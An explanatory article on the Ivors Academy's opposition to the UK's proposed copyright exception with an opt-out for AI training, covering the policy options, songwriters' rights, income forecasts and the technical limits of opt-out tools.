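# The Ivors Academy's opposition to the opt-out in the UK Copyright and AI consultation of 2024–25

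## What the government proposed, and the case for it

In December 2024 the UK government proposed changing copyright law to let companies train artificial intelligence (AI) models on songs, books, pictures and other copyright works without asking first, unless the rights holder had given notice that a work could not be used. This notice is called an opt-out, or a "rights reservation" in the government's terms. The Ivors Academy, the professional association of Britain's songwriters and composers, opposed the change and held that training on music needs the creator's explicit consent and fair payment. The dispute is mainly about generative AI models, which learn patterns from very large collections of existing work and produce new text, images or music.

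The Academy dates from 1944 and has about 2,000 members, according to *Ivors Academy*, an undated profile by the International Council of Music Creators (CIAM). Members elect a Senate, the Senate elects a Board and the Board elects the chair, as Record of the Day explained when the songwriter Tom Gray won re-election as chair. Elton John became the first president in 2026 (Dork, *Elton John has become the inaugural President of The Ivors Academy*). The chief executive is Roberto Neri, whom the Labour leader nominated for a life peerage (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *Political Peerages July 2026*). He still held the post, as Lord Neri, in November 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Ludovico Einaudi, Max Richter and Daniel Pemberton among winners*). The Academy also campaigns through the Council of Music Makers (CMM), which it runs jointly with the Musicians' Union and three groups that represent featured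 artists, record producers and artists' managers. All five belong to UK Music, the umbrella body for the whole industry, alongside the associations for record labels and music publishers.

### Copying, and what the law already allowed

To train a music model, a developer gathers recordings, scores or lyrics, often with software that downloads them automatically from the web. A training program then analyses the files and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. This process involves copying the works, even if the developer deletes the files afterwards, and copyright gives the owner of a work the right to authorise or forbid copying. The consultation document, the Intellectual Property Office's *Copyright and AI* (2024), starts from the rule that copying for training "requires a licence from the relevant right holders unless an exception applies". An exception permits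 a use of a work without the owner's permission.

The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 already contains two exceptions relevant to AI training. Section 29A, in force since 2014, covers text and data mining (TDM), which means copying and analysing large amounts of material by computer to find patterns. The consultation treats AI training as a form of TDM. Anyone with lawful access to a work may mine it for non-commercial research, and the owner cannot opt out, but the exception does not cover a company building a commercial music generator. Section 28A permits temporary copies, such as those in a browser's cache, if they are transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technological process, serve only to enable a lawful use and have no economic significance of their own. Some developers argued that training copies meet these conditions. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation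 founded by the former Labour prime minister, objected in 2025 that if section 28A already covered data mining, it is hard to see why section 29A was needed.

The doubt also extended to models trained abroad. Copyright law applies where the copying takes place, so their developers can argue that UK law does not cover the training. Rights holders rejected both arguments. The photo agency Getty Images was then suing Stability AI in the High Court, but the government expected the courts to take several years to settle such questions, if they settled them at all.

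For these reasons ministers called the law disputed. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya was more sceptical. Its *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024) noted that rights holders would see nothing unclear in a rule that the consultation document itself states in a sentence. On that view, the government was making a policy choice in favour of developers and describing it as clarification. This criticism has some merit, because the general rule was clear enough. The uncertainty was about how far one narrow exception and the law's territorial limits restricted it.

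### The two copyrights in a recorded song

A recorded song carries two copyrights, one in the composition (the song as written) and one in the particular sound recording of it. A developer who downloads a single audio file copies both works. The composition must be original, meaning its author's own intellectual creation. The recording doesn't have to meet that test, and its first owner is whoever arranged its production.

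Different people usually control the copyright in a song and the copyright in a recording of it. The British Copyright Council's *Our members* lists PRS for Music as the body for songwriters, composers and music publishers, and PPL as the one for performers and recording rights holders. Both are collecting societies, which license the rights of many members together and pass on the money. A songwriter commonly assigns or licenses rights in the composition to a publisher, a collecting society or both, so the rights holder who can opt out may be someone other than the writer. The Intellectual Property Office acknowledged that the party with ultimate control over a reservation of rights will "often not be the original creator or performer". It added that creators could agree in their contracts what uses to permit.

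Composers may have little room to negotiate, however. The Ivors Academy's *written evidence (CRF0038)* to a House of Lords committee in 2022 cited its 2019 survey of media composers, who write for film, television and games. Some 35% had taken buyouts or similar deals, in which the composer gives up rights for an upfront fee, and 64% described the commissioning environment as coercive. The Academy was campaigning against buyouts at the time, so it was an interested party, but its figures cover the people whose contracts the proposal relied on.

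### From the 2022 plan to the consultation

In 2022, after an earlier consultation, the Conservative government decided to allow data mining for any purpose, including commercial AI training, with no opt-out. The Ivors Academy told the Lords committee that this would inflict "the maximum potential harm" on the creative industries, partly because rights holders could not opt out. The Academy asked instead for a licensing system that would pay human authors. After opposition from across the creative sector, the government dropped the plan and tried to broker a voluntary code of practice between AI developers and rights holders, but those talks failed.

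Labour, in office from July 2024, returned to the exception and added the opt-out that the 2022 version had lacked. This helps explain why ministers could present the plan as a compromise, and why one of them, as Mishcon de Reya noted, called it a "win win".

The consultation opened on 17 December 2024 and closed on 25 February 2025. The government said it would judge every proposal against three aims:

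- **Control:** rights holders should be able to control the use of their work by AI models, license it and seek payment.
- **Access:** developers should be able to use large volumes of online material easily and lawfully.
- **Transparency:** the law should be clear, and developers should disclose more about the works they train on and what their models produce.

It then set out four options.

| Option | Rule for AI training | The government's assessment |
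|---|---|---|
| 0 | The law stays as it is. | Doubt continues for both sides, with the legal risk likely to weigh most on small firms and new entrants. |
| 1 | Training always needs an express licence, and firms serving the UK cannot escape this by training abroad. | Rights holders gain control and a clear route to payment, but the UK becomes much less attractive for AI development. |
| 2 | Developers may mine copyright works for any purpose without permission, under few or no restrictions. | AI investment benefits, but rights holders lose control and payment, and the rule may conflict with treaties. |
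| 3 | Developers may mine works to which they have lawful access, unless the rights holder has reserved the rights. | This could meet all three aims, if transparency duties support it. |

Option 1 was the closest to what the Academy wanted. The government accepted that it would give creators a clear route to payment, but argued that developers could train their models elsewhere and that the UK would struggle to keep those models out of its market. If the UK did keep them out, the government said, British users might lose access to some of the most capable models. It also said licensing might not increase. The government preferred Option 3.

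### How Option 3 would work

The first condition was lawful access. A developer could mine a work that was openly available on the internet, or one it could access under a contract such as a subscription. The Intellectual Property Office saw this as an early chance for rights holders to earn money, since they could include the value of mining in the subscription price. Rights holders can't do this with a song that anyone can hear free online.

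Under the proposal, a developer with lawful access to a work could by default copy and analyse it for any purpose, including commercial ones, without paying.

Rights holders who objected to AI training on their works would have to reserve their rights. For works online, the government wanted the notice in a machine-readable format, standardised as far as possible, so that developers' software could detect it. It described three existing tools. A file called robots.txt lists the parts of a website that visiting software should stay out of. Metadata, information attached to the file itself, can mark a single work as unavailable for training. A registry lets rights holders list works that developers should not use. The government admitted that these tools had significant technical limits and that developers had not adopted them consistently.

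If any one of the rights holders in a work made a valid reservation, the exception would cease to apply to that work, so a single co-owner of a song could block its use. But the reservation might apply only to a particular copy, and the same song could appear elsewhere online without one. The government said only that it "may be desirable" for the reservation to cover other copies too, and asked respondents what a developer should have to do when another copy had no reservation.

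If a rights holder reserved a work, ordinary copyright law would apply, and developers would need a licence to copy it for training. The government expected a market to grow from this, in which rights holders would reserve valuable material and sell access to it, directly or through collecting societies. It expected developers to use the rest, which it described as usually of lower value, for free under the exception.

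The last part was transparency. Developers might have to disclose the works and datasets they had used, identify their web crawlers (software that collects material) and state each one's purpose, keep records, and show that they had complied with reservations. The government left the level of detail open. It worried about trade secrets and the burden on small firms, and pointed to the European Union's rule, which requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content rather than a full list of works.

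The government said it would not introduce the exception without effective measures on both rights reservation and transparency. It suggested that its preferred package could take effect once suitable technology was in place, but adequate tools did not yet exist. The creative industries minister, Bryant (2024), told Parliament on the first day of the consultation that the exception and the opt-out could succeed together only if someone could build a practical technical means of reserving rights.

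### The supporters' case

Ministers first argued for legal certainty. In a launch-day statement reported in Music Week's *Music industry voices concerns as UK government launches consultation on copyright*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the existing framework helped neither the creative industries nor the AI sector compete globally. Large developers can tolerate unclear law because they can train abroad, but small British firms often cannot. Rights holders who suspect infringement face years of expensive litigation. A statute could clarify the law for all of them.

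The supporters' best argument is probably the one about where training happens. A licensing requirement in UK law protects a British songwriter only against copying in Britain. If developers respond by training in the United States or Japan, the songwriter has little opportunity to use that right. A somewhat weaker right could be worth more if developers trained in the UK under it. *Permission to Learn*, a paper from the centre-right think tank Onward, notes that none of the most prominent large language models was trained in the UK, and that even Stability AI, a London company, says it does all its training overseas.

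It is much less certain that Option 3 would bring that training to the UK, and even supporters were cautious on this point. The Tony Blair Institute listed scarce computing capacity, high energy costs and a shortage of talent among the other reasons developers train elsewhere. Onward thought the opt-out was unlikely to attract significant investment, since training would remain simpler and cheaper in countries without one. It preferred Option 2, with a light version of Option 3 as a workable second best. It also cited an estimate by Julia Willemyns of the Centre for British Progress that even the opt-out model would cost the UK at least £29.9 billion of GDP over five years by sending AI investment abroad. If that is right, songwriters would lose the default of consent under Option 3, and the UK might not gain the investment meant to justify it.

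A more modest argument for the opt-out was that it would align the UK with the EU. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive already permits data mining for any purpose subject to an opt-out, so many developers and rights holders knew the model. The government conceded, however, that it had been applied inconsistently in practice. A similar UK rule would spare companies a separate British regime. The Tony Blair Institute also argued that strict enforcement against American developers could strain relations with a US administration hostile to AI regulation.

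Both think tanks also argued from principle that training is closer to learning than to copying. The Tony Blair Institute wrote that people read newspapers and sell what they know, and artists are influenced by what they see in galleries, without owing anyone a further fee. On this view, copyright should restrict what a model produces, not what it learns from. Onward compared a model to a doctoral student who absorbs thousands of texts, and saw no reason why learning should become unlawful because of its scale. The analogy is a reasonable argument about what the law ought to be, but a weaker one about what the law is, because a student does not ordinarily download a copy of every work first, and Onward accepts that developers may do so. The Tony Blair Institute also accepted that people can sometimes recover individual training works from a finished model.

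Another argument was that licensing would be impractical. Onward argued that no developer could obtain licences from billions of separate sources, many of them old web pages with no traceable owner, and that any one work is worth too little to a model to justify the negotiation. It added that competition between developers, many of which offer free versions, would leave little revenue to share anyway. This argument is persuasive for text scraped from the open web, but music is easier to license because publishers and collecting societies already hold large catalogues and license them in bulk. The Intellectual Property Office itself said collective licences were often the most efficient way to license large numbers of works. The Tony Blair Institute even cited a generative music model from the company Beatoven.ai that was built entirely on licensed material.

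Supporters also told creators that the opt-out would give them more control than they had in practice. Under the existing law, a songwriter could forbid training but usually could not find out whether it had happened, which the government said "effectively prevents creative industries from exercising their rights". Option 3 would give the songwriter's side a recognised way to refuse, disclosure to check whether developers had complied, and a basis for selling licences. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, said that musicians and other creators "should have the ability to know and control how their content is used". The CMM answered the same day that explicit consent must come from music-makers themselves, its term for songwriters, artists, musicians and producers. Under Option 3, the power to refuse would belong to the rights holder, which for a song is often a publisher or a collecting society.

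## Why the Academy said an opt-out was unfair to songwriters

*Sound Check*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that the Academy and the Musicians' Union argued that the proposals risked letting developers train on creators' works without permission, transparency or fair payment. A search found no public copy of the Academy's own response to the consultation, or of any guidance to members on responding, so its case has to be drawn from its public statements, often made jointly with other bodies. In the published part of a May 2025 interview, Music Week's *'It's on the labels to deliver'*, Neri said that lobbying on AI had "taken up a lot of bandwidth" but did not discuss the opt-out.

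### What the joint statements asked for

The fullest statement from the consultation period is the joint response to the launch by the Council of Music Makers (2024). It demanded that rights holders or technology companies always get explicit consent from music-makers before an AI model uses their music, lyrics, likeness or voice. It also demanded that every music-maker receive fair pay for their contribution when the music industry licenses work to AI companies.

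The statement did not mention the opt-out or indicate which of the four options the CMM preferred. But the CMM's opposition to an opt-out follows from the first demand, because a developer who may copy a song until somebody objects does not have explicit consent. The demand also applies to rights holders, so a publisher's agreement would not be enough without the writer's.

The CMM added that it stood by its "five fundamentals" of 2023, which deal with exceptions directly. The preamble to the Council of Music Makers' *Five fundamentals for music and AI* asks lawmakers to ensure that "no new copyright exceptions are introduced", which rules out Option 3 with or without a working opt-out. The fundamentals themselves are:

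1. Each music-maker must explicitly consent before anyone trains a model on their music under a licensing deal. Neither rights holders nor technology companies may infer that consent.
2. Nobody may exploit a music-maker's publicity, personality or personal data rights without explicit consent, and the government should strengthen these rights.
3. Music-makers who give permission must share in the proceeds, including those from music that the trained models generate.
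4. AI companies and rights holders must consult music-makers and agree with them how to divide the revenue.
5. AI companies must label AI-generated works and keep complete, available records of their training music. Rights holders must disclose their AI deals and the works each deal includes.

The Council of Music Makers (CMM) launched the list at the Academy's summit on music and AI in London. According to its *UK music-makers call for consent, respect and remuneration to be central*, the CMM also produced a template letter for artists and songwriters to send to their labels, distributors and publishers. Senders used the letter to tell these companies to seek their permission before allowing any AI training on their music. In practice this is a notice of objection, so the CMM was already asking individual writers to do some of the work that an opt-out would require. But the CMM did not regard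 writers who never sent the letter as having agreed to the training.

Creators' groups used different language at that stage. PRS for Music's *Ivors Academy Global Creators Summit 2023* quotes Nicola Solomon, then chair of the Creators' Rights Alliance, asking for creators to have "the choice to opt in or out". When the Academy complained in 2022 about the lack of an opt-out, it also asked for licensing, so the missing opt-out was only one of its objections. This makes its rejection of an opt-out two years later less inconsistent than it could look.

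### From permission to competition

The joint statements give few reasons for their demands, but together with the Academy's earlier evidence and Neri's remarks, they support an argument that begins with the ordinary rule of copyright and ends with competition from AI music. Supporters of Option 3 have a reply to each step.

The owner of a work normally decides who may copy it. The Ivors Academy told the Lords committee in 2022 that British copyright laws "put licensing first", and that the industry had found ways to license broadcasting, CDs, downloads and streaming as each arrived. That reasoning would make AI training the next use to license. But copyright has never required permission for every use. Section 29A already lets non-commercial researchers mine songs with no opt-out, and the five fundamentals oppose new exceptions without asking Parliament to repeal that one. The Academy therefore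 can't rely on the general rule alone, and also has to show why commercial training should not be another exception.

One reason is that Option 3 would let a developer copy a song without paying if its owners said nothing. Under the existing rule, a developer who hears nothing from the owners has no permission. Some owners would stay silent because they did not mind, but others would not have heard of the scheme or would not know that a copy of the song was online, and the exception would apply to all of them.

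The exception would remove the legal requirement for consent to use unreserved works, rather than infer consent from anyone. A supporter could raise this distinction in its defence, but the Academy was objecting to the removal of that requirement. Onward's point about untraceable owners is a stronger defence of the default, though it is weaker for songs that publishers and collecting societies already license.

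The default would also affect the price of a licence. The British Copyright Council's *BCC Copyright and AI Submission* argued that an exception with rights reservation "equates to free access to UK copyright works" and would not promote licensing. Jo Twist, chief executive of the BPI, the record labels' association, told Music Week that the exception would give technology companies even less reason to license. The government, by contrast, expected reservations to create a licensing market. Both effects are possible. A developer might still pay for a famous catalogue, but it would have little reason to pay for a little-known writer's work if it could train on millions of unreserved songs for nothing.

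### Who would have to object

Individual songwriters have little time or money to reserve their rights. The Academy's 2022 evidence cited government research showing that up to 70% of people working in music, performing and visual arts were self-employed or freelance. These workers have no legal department to watch for new AI models. In the May 2025 interview, Neri was still asking record labels to pay songwriters "bare expenses" for turning up to work.

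UK Music called the opt-out system "confusing and difficult to navigate", according to Classical Music's *Music industry voices call for AI rethink*, because creators would have to opt out of each AI company's policy separately. The standard machine-readable notices that the government wanted would remove much of that repetition, but songwriters would often depend on other people to attach them. The Academy estimated that creators lose £500 million a year in unpaid royalties because of bad or missing metadata. Companies that leave songwriters' names off files, even when payment depends on them, may be little more careful with opt-out notices.

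Collective reservation is the best answer to the burden of opting out. According to PRS for Music's *written evidence (LLM0071)*, the society represents more than 165,000 songwriters, composers and publishers. If such a society could reserve its whole repertoire at once, most professional writers would not need to opt out themselves. Since one co-owner's reservation would cover the whole song, this would also protect members' co-writers who do not belong to the society. But a society could do this only if its members had given it the necessary rights, and writers who release music on their own might still have to opt out themselves.

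If societies reserved nearly all commercial music by default, developers would need licences for nearly all of it. Collective reservation would therefore answer the Academy's objection mainly by restoring the rule the Academy preferred. It would also create a difficulty for the government, because the exception would give developers little of the music they wanted.

Ministers also replied that creators were not giving up much. In the launch statement that Music Week reported, the government said that many creators and rights holders "have not been able to" strike licensing deals under the existing law. Under that law, they also have to find the copying and then sue over it, which is hardly easier than filing a notice. This is a fair criticism of the existing law, but it is a better argument for transparency than for an exception. Parliament could require complete records of training music,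 as the CMM's fifth fundamental asks, and leave the need for permission in place.

### Songwriters and their publishers

Some songwriters have transferred their right to object, so they would depend on somebody else to reserve the rights. The 2019 survey in the Academy's evidence found that 41% of media composers had given up more of their mechanical rights (the rights to reproduce a composition) than they wanted to. The Academy said composers who resisted buyouts feared a "blacklist", or losing repeat commissions to more compliant colleagues.

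However, music publishers also opposed an exception in 2024. MPA's *Government proposes copyright exception for AI* records that their association opposed one regardless of the reservation mechanism attached. Neri called publishers "important partners for songwriters and composers" in MusicRadar's *If industry solutions fall short*. A publisher that opposes free training has good reason to reserve its catalogue, and more staff to do it than a songwriter has.

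The two sides are more likely to disagree once a developer offers money. Complete Music Update's *UK government proposes copyright exception* (2024) noted that the music industry largely agreed that AI companies needed permission but disagreed over who could give it. MusicRadar's *Stop AI crushing music* reported that UK Music's plan left the choice to the creator or the creator's chosen rights holder. The CMM wanted the creator's explicit consent in every case.

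This part of the Academy's argument applies to the existing law as well as to an opt-out. A publisher that owns the copyright in a song can already generally license it, subject to its contract with the writer, and Option 1 would not have changed that. Defeating Option 3 would therefore not have given songwriters the personal veto the CMM was asking for. Parliament would also have had to add a right that survives the transfer of copyright, or publishers would have had to grant one by contract.

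### Competition from the trained models

Neri complained in the MusicRadar article that developers were training models on songwriters' work without permission, and that these models "then compete with their music". The Academy had raised the same fear in 2022, though it then knew of no case of AI replacing a human composer. Some of its media composers reported that production companies were demanding their stems, the separate audio tracks for each instrument. The Academy worried that the companies might use the stems to train AI to replace the composers. It warned that AI-generated music could gain a "manifestly unfair advantage" from the human work behind it.

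Copyright law doesn't prevent competition in itself. Songwriters learn from other songwriters and then compete with them, and the think tanks' comparison between training and learning relies on this. But AI can flood the market for background music on a scale that a human imitator can't. By July 2024, users of Suno, a service that turns a text prompt into a finished song, were generating about 860,000 tracks a day, according to PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI in Music, and Audiovisual* (2024).

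The Academy would find it harder to answer the objection that requiring consent would not stop AI from competing with composers. A model trained on licensed songs, or trained lawfully abroad, can replace a composer just as effectively. A consent rule would let songwriters withhold their work or charge for its use, but it would not stop them from losing commissions to the finished model. The competition argument therefore supports fair payment better than it supports the belief that consent would keep human composers in work.

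### The forecast of lost income

In The Ivors Academy's undated statement *Impact of Gen AI on the music industry*, Neri said that songwriters and media composers "face losing nearly a quarter of their income by 2028" and that AI companies stood to gain €4 billion from unlicensed copying. He named no source, but the figures match those in CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI*, published on 4 December 2024, about two weeks before the consultation opened. CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies for songwriters and other authors, commissioned the study from the consultancy PMP Strategy. The study's main finding was that 24% of music creators' revenues would be at risk by 2028, with a cumulative loss of €10 billion over five years.

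PMP Strategy began with the royalties that CISAC's member societies collect worldwide and grouped them by type of use. For each type, it estimated revenue in 2023 and projected it to 2028 as though generative AI did not exist, using past growth and current payment rules. It then estimated what share AI-generated music would displace and added up the losses. The displacement rates were judgements, informed by market data, workshops with CISAC members and about 50 interviews across music and film. PMP Strategy checked its assumptions with CISAC and the societies, which had an interest in the result.

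The 24% is thus a loss compared with a hypothetical 2028 without AI. Songwriters would not necessarily earn a quarter less than they do now, although "face losing nearly a quarter of their income" suggests they would. If royalties would otherwise have grown from 100 to 130 over the five years, taking away 24% would leave about 99. Growth of roughly 5.6% a year without AI would offset the whole loss in cash terms.

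The music estimate also covers only royalties that pass through collecting societies, so it leaves out the upfront fees that are very important to media composers, whom Neri mentioned. Their losses could be larger than the study implies, since its forecast was that AI output would account for about 60% of the revenues of music libraries, which supply ready-made tracks for film, television and advertising, against about 20% for streaming platforms. The estimate is global, and the headline figures do not include a separate result for the UK.

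The study also did not estimate the effect of Option 3. CISAC presented the losses as the result of leaving regulation unchanged, and most of the displacement could occur under any of the four options. The €4 billion is a projection of what AI music services would earn in 2028 alone. CISAC attributes all of it to unlicensed copying, but PMP Strategy's method also counts tools that help professionals edit or master recordings, and the study mentions a music generator trained on licensed catalogues.

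Later evidence does not test the forecast directly. Venable (2026), a US law firm, still cited the 24% in September 2026 but warned against treating such studies as definitive forecasts. UK Music put the whole industry's contribution to the economy at £7.6 billion for 2023. In March 2026, when ministers dropped their preference for Option 3, UK Music's chief executive spoke of £8 billion and 220,000 people, as MusicRadar's *Push the reset button on the debate on AI and copyright* reported. These totals also include businesses such as labels and venues, so they could rise while songwriters' royalties fell. The forecast is reasonable evidence that people in the industry in 2024 expected serious displacement, but weak evidence of how much songwriters have lost.

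### The same demand made of labels and publishers

AI music services soon seemed less likely to remain unlicensed. The major labels had sued Suno and a rival generator, Udio, and most music creators supported the labels, according to Complete Music Update. Universal Music then made licensing deals with Udio and another AI company, Stability. Creators wanted to know whether Universal would ask them before including their work and how it would share the money.

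In November 2025 the Council of Music Makers' *Action Required* set three conditions for deals of this kind: consent, control and compensation. It said, "Consent must be opt-in, not opt-out." It also said music-makers must control the use of their work both when a company trains a model and when the model generates music, and must receive a fair share of all AI income, including lump sums, legal settlements and shares in the AI company. A label or publisher might otherwise treat such payments as its own, since they do not come from the use of any particular song.

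According to Complete Music Update, the CMM said it had asked the major record companies about AI licensing in July 2023 and still had no answers. The North American songwriters' group MCNA was also suspicious, and refused to rely on assurances about the "alleged opt-in consent provisions" until it could read the entire deal. In *A safe, responsible and profitable ecosystem of music*, Campos Valverde and Kaye (2026) criticise the industry more generally, arguing that its contradictions reveal "a fundamentally misunderstood notion of universal AI ethics".

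By 2026 the default that the Academy had opposed in legislation was appearing in private contracts. The Academy and 28 other organisations published an open letter about it on 22 June. *Artists And Songwriters Must Not Be Pressured Into AI Deals*, the text from the European Music Managers Alliance (EMMA), says that major labels and publishers were writing to tell artists and songwriters that they would be opted in to AI uses by default. It also says that people signing new contracts were finding AI clauses among the standard terms. EMMA's later copy of the letter lists 37 signatories.

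The letter asks for "no default opt-ins" and "no forced AI clauses". It says that consent must cover a specific use for a stated period, and that creators must know how to withdraw it. It also says that companies must not make consent a condition of a new contract or penalise anyone who refuses. According to Hot Press' *AIM Ireland and other Industry bodies call for consent to be offered* (2026), Neri said that songwriters must be able to refuse a deal, understand its terms and share fairly in the proceeds.

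The Academy was consistent in asking its own industry to follow the same rule it had asked of AI developers. But a version of Onward's objection applies to that rule. If every writer of a song must agree individually, a publisher licensing a large catalogue faces many separate requests, and one co-writer who cannot be reached could keep a song out of a deal that the others want. The licensing market is growing nonetheless. The Line of Best Fit's *Global coalition demands consent in music industry AI agreements* cites a count by WPI Economics of 274 commercial deals between AI developers and the creative industries, but the count doesn't show how many had the individual creators' consent.

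The legal basis for the letter's demands is also uneven. The letter says that artists and songwriters remain the primary holders of many of the rights involved, and names moral, neighbouring, image and personality rights. It does not name the copyright in the composition, which a developer needs to copy a song and which songwriters often transfer. When they have transferred it, the letter depends largely on persuading publishers to ask them anyway. Neri was also seeking legislation. In July 2026 he urged Ireland's prime minister to use the country's EU presidency to champion laws that protect and pay music creators, according to *The Ivors Academy urges Irish government to use EU presidency to lead* (Glynn, 2026).

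## Whether an opt-out could work for songs

Many creators doubted that an opt-out could work at all, and the arguments about consent and burden would apply even if it worked perfectly. The Creators' Rights Alliance told the consultation that opting out would be "impossible" for large volumes of works, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026). "Impossible" could mean that the necessary tool cannot be built, that nobody has built it yet, that it costs too much, or that developers ignore it. The report found that existing tools did not meet all rights holders' needs, and that adoption and compliance were problems.

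### Reserving a website

One way to reserve rights is by location, with a notice on the website that hosts the copy. The usual tool is the robots.txt file, which a well-behaved crawler reads before it collects anything else. Its rules can apply to one named crawler or to all of them, so a music publisher could keep an AI company's crawler away from its lyric pages and still let a search engine in.

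A robots.txt file takes little effort to set up, and developers already know how to read it. Google and Meta both supported robots.txt in their consultation responses, and the UK government said it would have treated robots.txt blocks as valid opt-outs under Option 3.

But robots.txt is only a request. The News Media Association complained that some AI developers' crawlers impersonate other companies' bots or human readers, and switch between internet addresses to avoid blocks. Website owners can use stronger measures, such as a tool from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that blocks crawlers at the network level and shows owners how often each one visits.

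The file also lists crawlers by name, so the owner must keep the list up to date. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards, has a working group on rules that would let a site accept or refuse whole categories of use, such as search or AI training. When the government wrote its report, the group had not agreed how to treat systems that look up web pages while answering a user's question. Really Simple Licensing, another new standard, builds on robots.txt to let a site state licence terms, including payment.

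The main weakness of a robots.txt opt-out for songwriters is that it applies to a site, not to a song. A writer can edit the file on their own website, but not the one on a streaming service, a video platform or a fan's blog. Better standards for robots.txt won't change this.

### Reserving a work

The alternative is to attach the reservation to the work. A rights holder can write it into the metadata in a file's header, which software can read wherever the file goes. TDM Rep, a protocol that industry developed in response to the EU's opt-out, can set different permissions for a web page and an image on that page. Adobe, the design software company, promoted a similar system called Content Credentials, which can attach a "do not train" tag to a single piece of content.

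Metadata is easy to lose, however. Music organisations told the UK government that third parties may remove it each time they copy a recording, for example when someone dubs a song into a video for a social platform. The Association of Photographers said that such data "is not robust, cannot be locked, and is editable at a later date". Platforms could choose to preserve it, and UK law already offers some protection against people removing rights information. But if a singer learns a song from a recording and records a new version, no metadata can pass from the old file to the new one.

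Fingerprinting, also called automatic content recognition, can identify a recording without a notice in the file. The software reduces the recording to a compact pattern of its acoustic features and looks for that pattern in a database of known recordings. It can often recognise a compressed or shortened copy. The BPI said that online platforms already use it widely to filter infringing uploads, and that the makers of Stable Audio Open, an audio-generating model, used it to remove copyright music from a dataset before training. This suggests that developers can screen a training set for known recordings. But a new performance of the same song has a different fingerprint, and matching melodies is harder than matching recordings.

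A fingerprint match also doesn't show whether the owner objects. A developer could find that out from a central register of reserved works. The reservation would still hold if a file lost its metadata, and it could cover copies that a developer already has. The European Commission has commissioned a feasibility study for such a register. A register would need more infrastructure than a notice in a file, and developers would have to consult it. For music, it would have to link each composition to its recordings, and someone would have to check who was entitled to reserve each work.

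### One song in several copies

Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who campaigns against unlicensed AI training, used the example of a choir to explain the problem of downstream copies, which other people make after a work is published. A choir buys a composer's sheet music and records the piece, and a radio station broadcasts the recording. The composer cannot attach an opt-out to that recording. The longer example here builds on his, and the parts added to it are illustrative.

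Ana, Ben and Cara write a song. One publisher controls Ana's and Ben's shares of the composition, and another controls Cara's. An artist records the song for a label. A choir buys the sheet music and makes its own recording, which a radio station broadcasts. Fans post clips of both recordings, and lyric sites quote the words. Suppose at first that both publishers want to refuse AI training.

| Copy | Who could put a notice on it | Would an earlier notice travel with it? | What else could identify the song |
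|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet music on the publishers' websites | The publishers | Yes, in exact copies of the file | Matching the words or the notes |
| The artist's recording on a streaming service | The label in the file, the service on its site | Only if the service keeps the label's metadata | A fingerprint of the recording |
| The choir's recording | The choir | No, because the choir made a new file | Melody or lyric matching, or a register that links the recording to the song |
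| The broadcast | The radio station, on its website | No, if a listener records it off the air | A fingerprint of the choir's recording, if a database holds one |
| Fans' clips | The fan in the file, the platform on its site | Often not, because platforms may remove metadata | A fingerprint, unless noise or speech hides the music |
| Lyric sites | The site's operator | No, if someone typed out the words | Text matching |

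The publishers own the composition in every copy but can put a notice only on the sheet music. A law could make their reservation cover all of these copies, whatever notice each one carries. Rights holders wanted this. The Alliance for IP, which represents copyright and other intellectual property owners, told the consultation that a reservation must apply "irrespective of when, where and how [a work] might be copied". AI developers preferred signals that a crawler can read where it finds the file. Under their approach, a developer could use the choir's recording unless the choir or its website had reserved it.

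If the label reserves the artist's recording, developers can't use that audio file under the exception, even if the publishers have done nothing, because the file contains both works. But the label has no rights in the choir's version, so only a reservation of the composition could cover every copy in the table.

Some of the fans' clips might not need an opt-out, because Option 3 applied only to works to which the developer had lawful access, and many rights holders argued that this excluded pirated material. But a crawler can't easily distinguish an unlicensed clip from a licensed one. Rights holders also argued that a licence to listen to music on a streaming service should not permit data mining. If they were right, the opt-out would matter most for copies that are lawfully free to hear or read online, many of which are controlled by people other than the songwriter.

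### When the co-owners disagree

Suppose Cara's publisher reserves the song and the other publisher does not. As the government described Option 3, one co-owner's reservation would be enough. Some respondents still thought it was unclear what would happen when collaborators disagreed. Parliament could settle this in the statute, but if it required every owner to reserve, one co-writer who did nothing would defeat the others' objections.

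Even with a clear legal rule, developers might miss the reservation. If Cara's publisher puts a notice only on its own website, a crawler that finds the sheet music on the other publisher's site will not find the notice. A shared register would solve this if it had a rule for conflicting entries.

Cara's publisher would also be preventing the other publisher from licensing the whole song for training, because in the UK a licence generally needs the agreement of all the joint owners. This protects Cara, but Ana and Ben might have wanted the money.

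### Opting out after training

Training adjusts a model's weights slightly for each batch of examples, so one song's influence is spread across numbers that a vast amount of other material has also shaped. Deleting the audio file from the dataset afterwards does not change the model. The reliable way to remove the song's influence is to retrain the model without it, but for a large model this is far too expensive to do after every objection. Cheaper methods suppress particular material, but it is hard to prove that they have removed every trace of a song.

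The law would therefore have to specify when a reservation takes effect, a question that Alina Trapova of University College London raised in her institute's consultation response. Suppose a developer downloads a song in January and releases a model trained on it in June, and the publishers reserve their rights in July. If only the download date matters, as many developers preferred, the developer can keep the January copy and use it to train its next model. If the developer must check for reservations before each training run, it has to leave the song out of the next model but can keep the June model in use. If the rule also covers existing models, the developer has to withdraw or retrain the June model.

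OpenAI objected that repeated checks would create "a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining". This objection is strong against a rule covering existing models, but weaker against a check before each new training run. With a good register, much of that check could be an automated comparison between two databases. Opted-out songs would then be kept out of future models, although existing models would keep whatever they had learned from them.

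For some models, an opt-out is useful only if it comes before training. CREATe's *Copyright and AI* (2025), the consultation submission of a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, pointed to powerful open-source models that people can run on a laptop. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can stop distributing it but can't recall their copies.

### Checking whether developers complied

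A songwriter who opts a song out usually can't tell from a trained model whether the developer respected the opt-out. An AI-generated track in a similar style proves little, and the UK government noted that a trained model might not contain copies of works or reproduce them in its outputs. Lyrics are sometimes an exception, because a model may repeat them almost word for word. When GEMA, the German music collecting society, sued OpenAI over song lyrics, the Munich Regional Court found that training on works and reproducing them in outputs can infringe copyright, according to the law firm Grünecker's *AI and Copyright*. But most songs in a training set may never reappear so recognisably.

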